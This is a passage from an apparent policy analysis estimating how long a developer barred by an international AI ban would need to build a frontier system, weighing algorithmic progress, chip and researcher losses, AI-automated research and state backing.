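The slower rates may suit this developer better, because most past gains came while companies were using more and more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At that scale they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites rates from this line of work of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest.

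These results also call for caution because the largest model tested had 29 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and the experiments did not test better training data. Epoch AI notes that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which suggests that data matters a lot.

A shortage of chips would not stop the developer from inventing new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two well-known open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. The study counts only the published experiments, not the failures before them. Barnett also found that the computation used to develop new innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a shortage may matter more later.

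Because the developer can read what researchers elsewhere publish, a ban that also restricted research could delay the developer longer than one that covered only training. If the ban halved the pace of improvement, so that the requirement fell 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, the wait would double to 4.2 years, and if progress stopped altogether, the gap would never close.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would leave the developer needing only 1.4 times the computation it has, and ordinary progress would close that gap in about four months.

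### Losing engineers or rented machines

Arrests and defections slow the developer's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. They also show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its proportional effect on output. Losing 1% of the researchers would then reduce research by about a third of 1%. For larger losses, under a simple version of this rule, a developer that loses a fraction *x* of its researchers would work at (1 − *x*)^(1/3) of its former speed.

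If methods improve in proportion, losing a fifth of the researchers slows progress by 7% and adds about two months to the 25 months. Losing half adds six to seven months. The rule treats researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the delay from losing the few people who know how to keep a very large training run going. It also overstates the delay for a developer that takes most of its methods from published papers.

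Now suppose the developer rents half its chips abroad, and a court closes the account during the three-month run. If finding another provider takes three months, the run finishes at most six weeks late. If the developer rented all its chips, it would lose up to three months, plus any work since the last checkpoint it had downloaded. Closing the account a year before the run would disrupt some experiments but hardly delay the run if the developer replaced the machines in time.

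The rate at which methods improve affects the wait far more than any of these losses. Across the estimates in the table, it changes the wait from seven months to almost six years. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer that permanently lost half its researchers and half its chips would need 41 months, 16 more than if it had lost nothing. If they improve tenfold a year, the same developer would need 20 months, less than an undisturbed developer needs at the threefold rate.

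### When AI systems do the research

Arresting or deterring researchers achieves less if AI systems can do their work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours worked by OpenAI's research staff. As recently as June 2026, the agents did less work than the staff.

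This does not mean that OpenAI produces three times as much research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's computing supply grew at the same time. It adds that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that people still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue.

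Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If AI made the developer's research 1.5 times as fast, the wait would fall from 25 months to 17. Even if the developer also lost half its researchers, the wait would be only 21 months. But workers' estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and the faster estimates of progress may already include some help from AI.

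Automation also shrinks the group of people that charges and rewards are meant to influence. If salaries fell from a third of costs to a tenth, losing half the researchers would slow the work by 7% instead of 21%. Secret projects would also be less likely to be reported. If 15 people knew about a project instead of 150, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from 78% to 14%.

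For now, automation might make some of the remaining people more important. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks only humans can do slow down the rest. Losing one of the few people who decide which experiments to run could then set the developer back more than losing one of many programmers. The developer must also divide its limited chips between running AI researchers and training the new system.

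These limits may not last if AI research begins to speed itself up. Methods would then no longer improve at a steady yearly rate, and the wait could become much shorter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this to happen, each one-point rise on an index of AI ability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% since coding agents arrived, and it has been rising. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading this as a probability. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do the research itself.

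### A business and a national project

Delay can make a commercial developer give up. Suppose a company spends $5 million a month and expects to earn $150 million from the finished system. If the system takes 25 months to build, it costs $125 million and still looks worthwhile. If losing half the company's chips extends that to 33 months, the cost rises to $165 million and the investors should stop paying. Sanctions that keep foreign customers away could have the same effect by reducing expected income. The government may also abandon a company it tolerates only for the taxes or bribes it pays, as the Russian authorities seem to have done with the exchange Cryptex.

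A state that considers the system vital to its security will not stop because of a $15 million loss. It can replace lost income, order engineers to join the project, forbid them to travel, and take chips from universities and other companies. If the extra chips double the developer's supply, they save almost eight months, the same amount of time that police would add by removing half the chips. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

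Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "breakout time" to mean how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited activity. One open question they list is how much a state that broke a ban could expand its AI chip production if it made this a very high priority. A state that succeeded would no longer have to wait for better methods, and blocking foreign supplies would do little to slow it.

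Foreign pressure could also turn a business into a national project. A government that had paid little attention to a local AI company might conclude from the indictments and sanctions that the company was building something valuable. The government could then shut the company down to win favour abroad, or take over the work and fund it.
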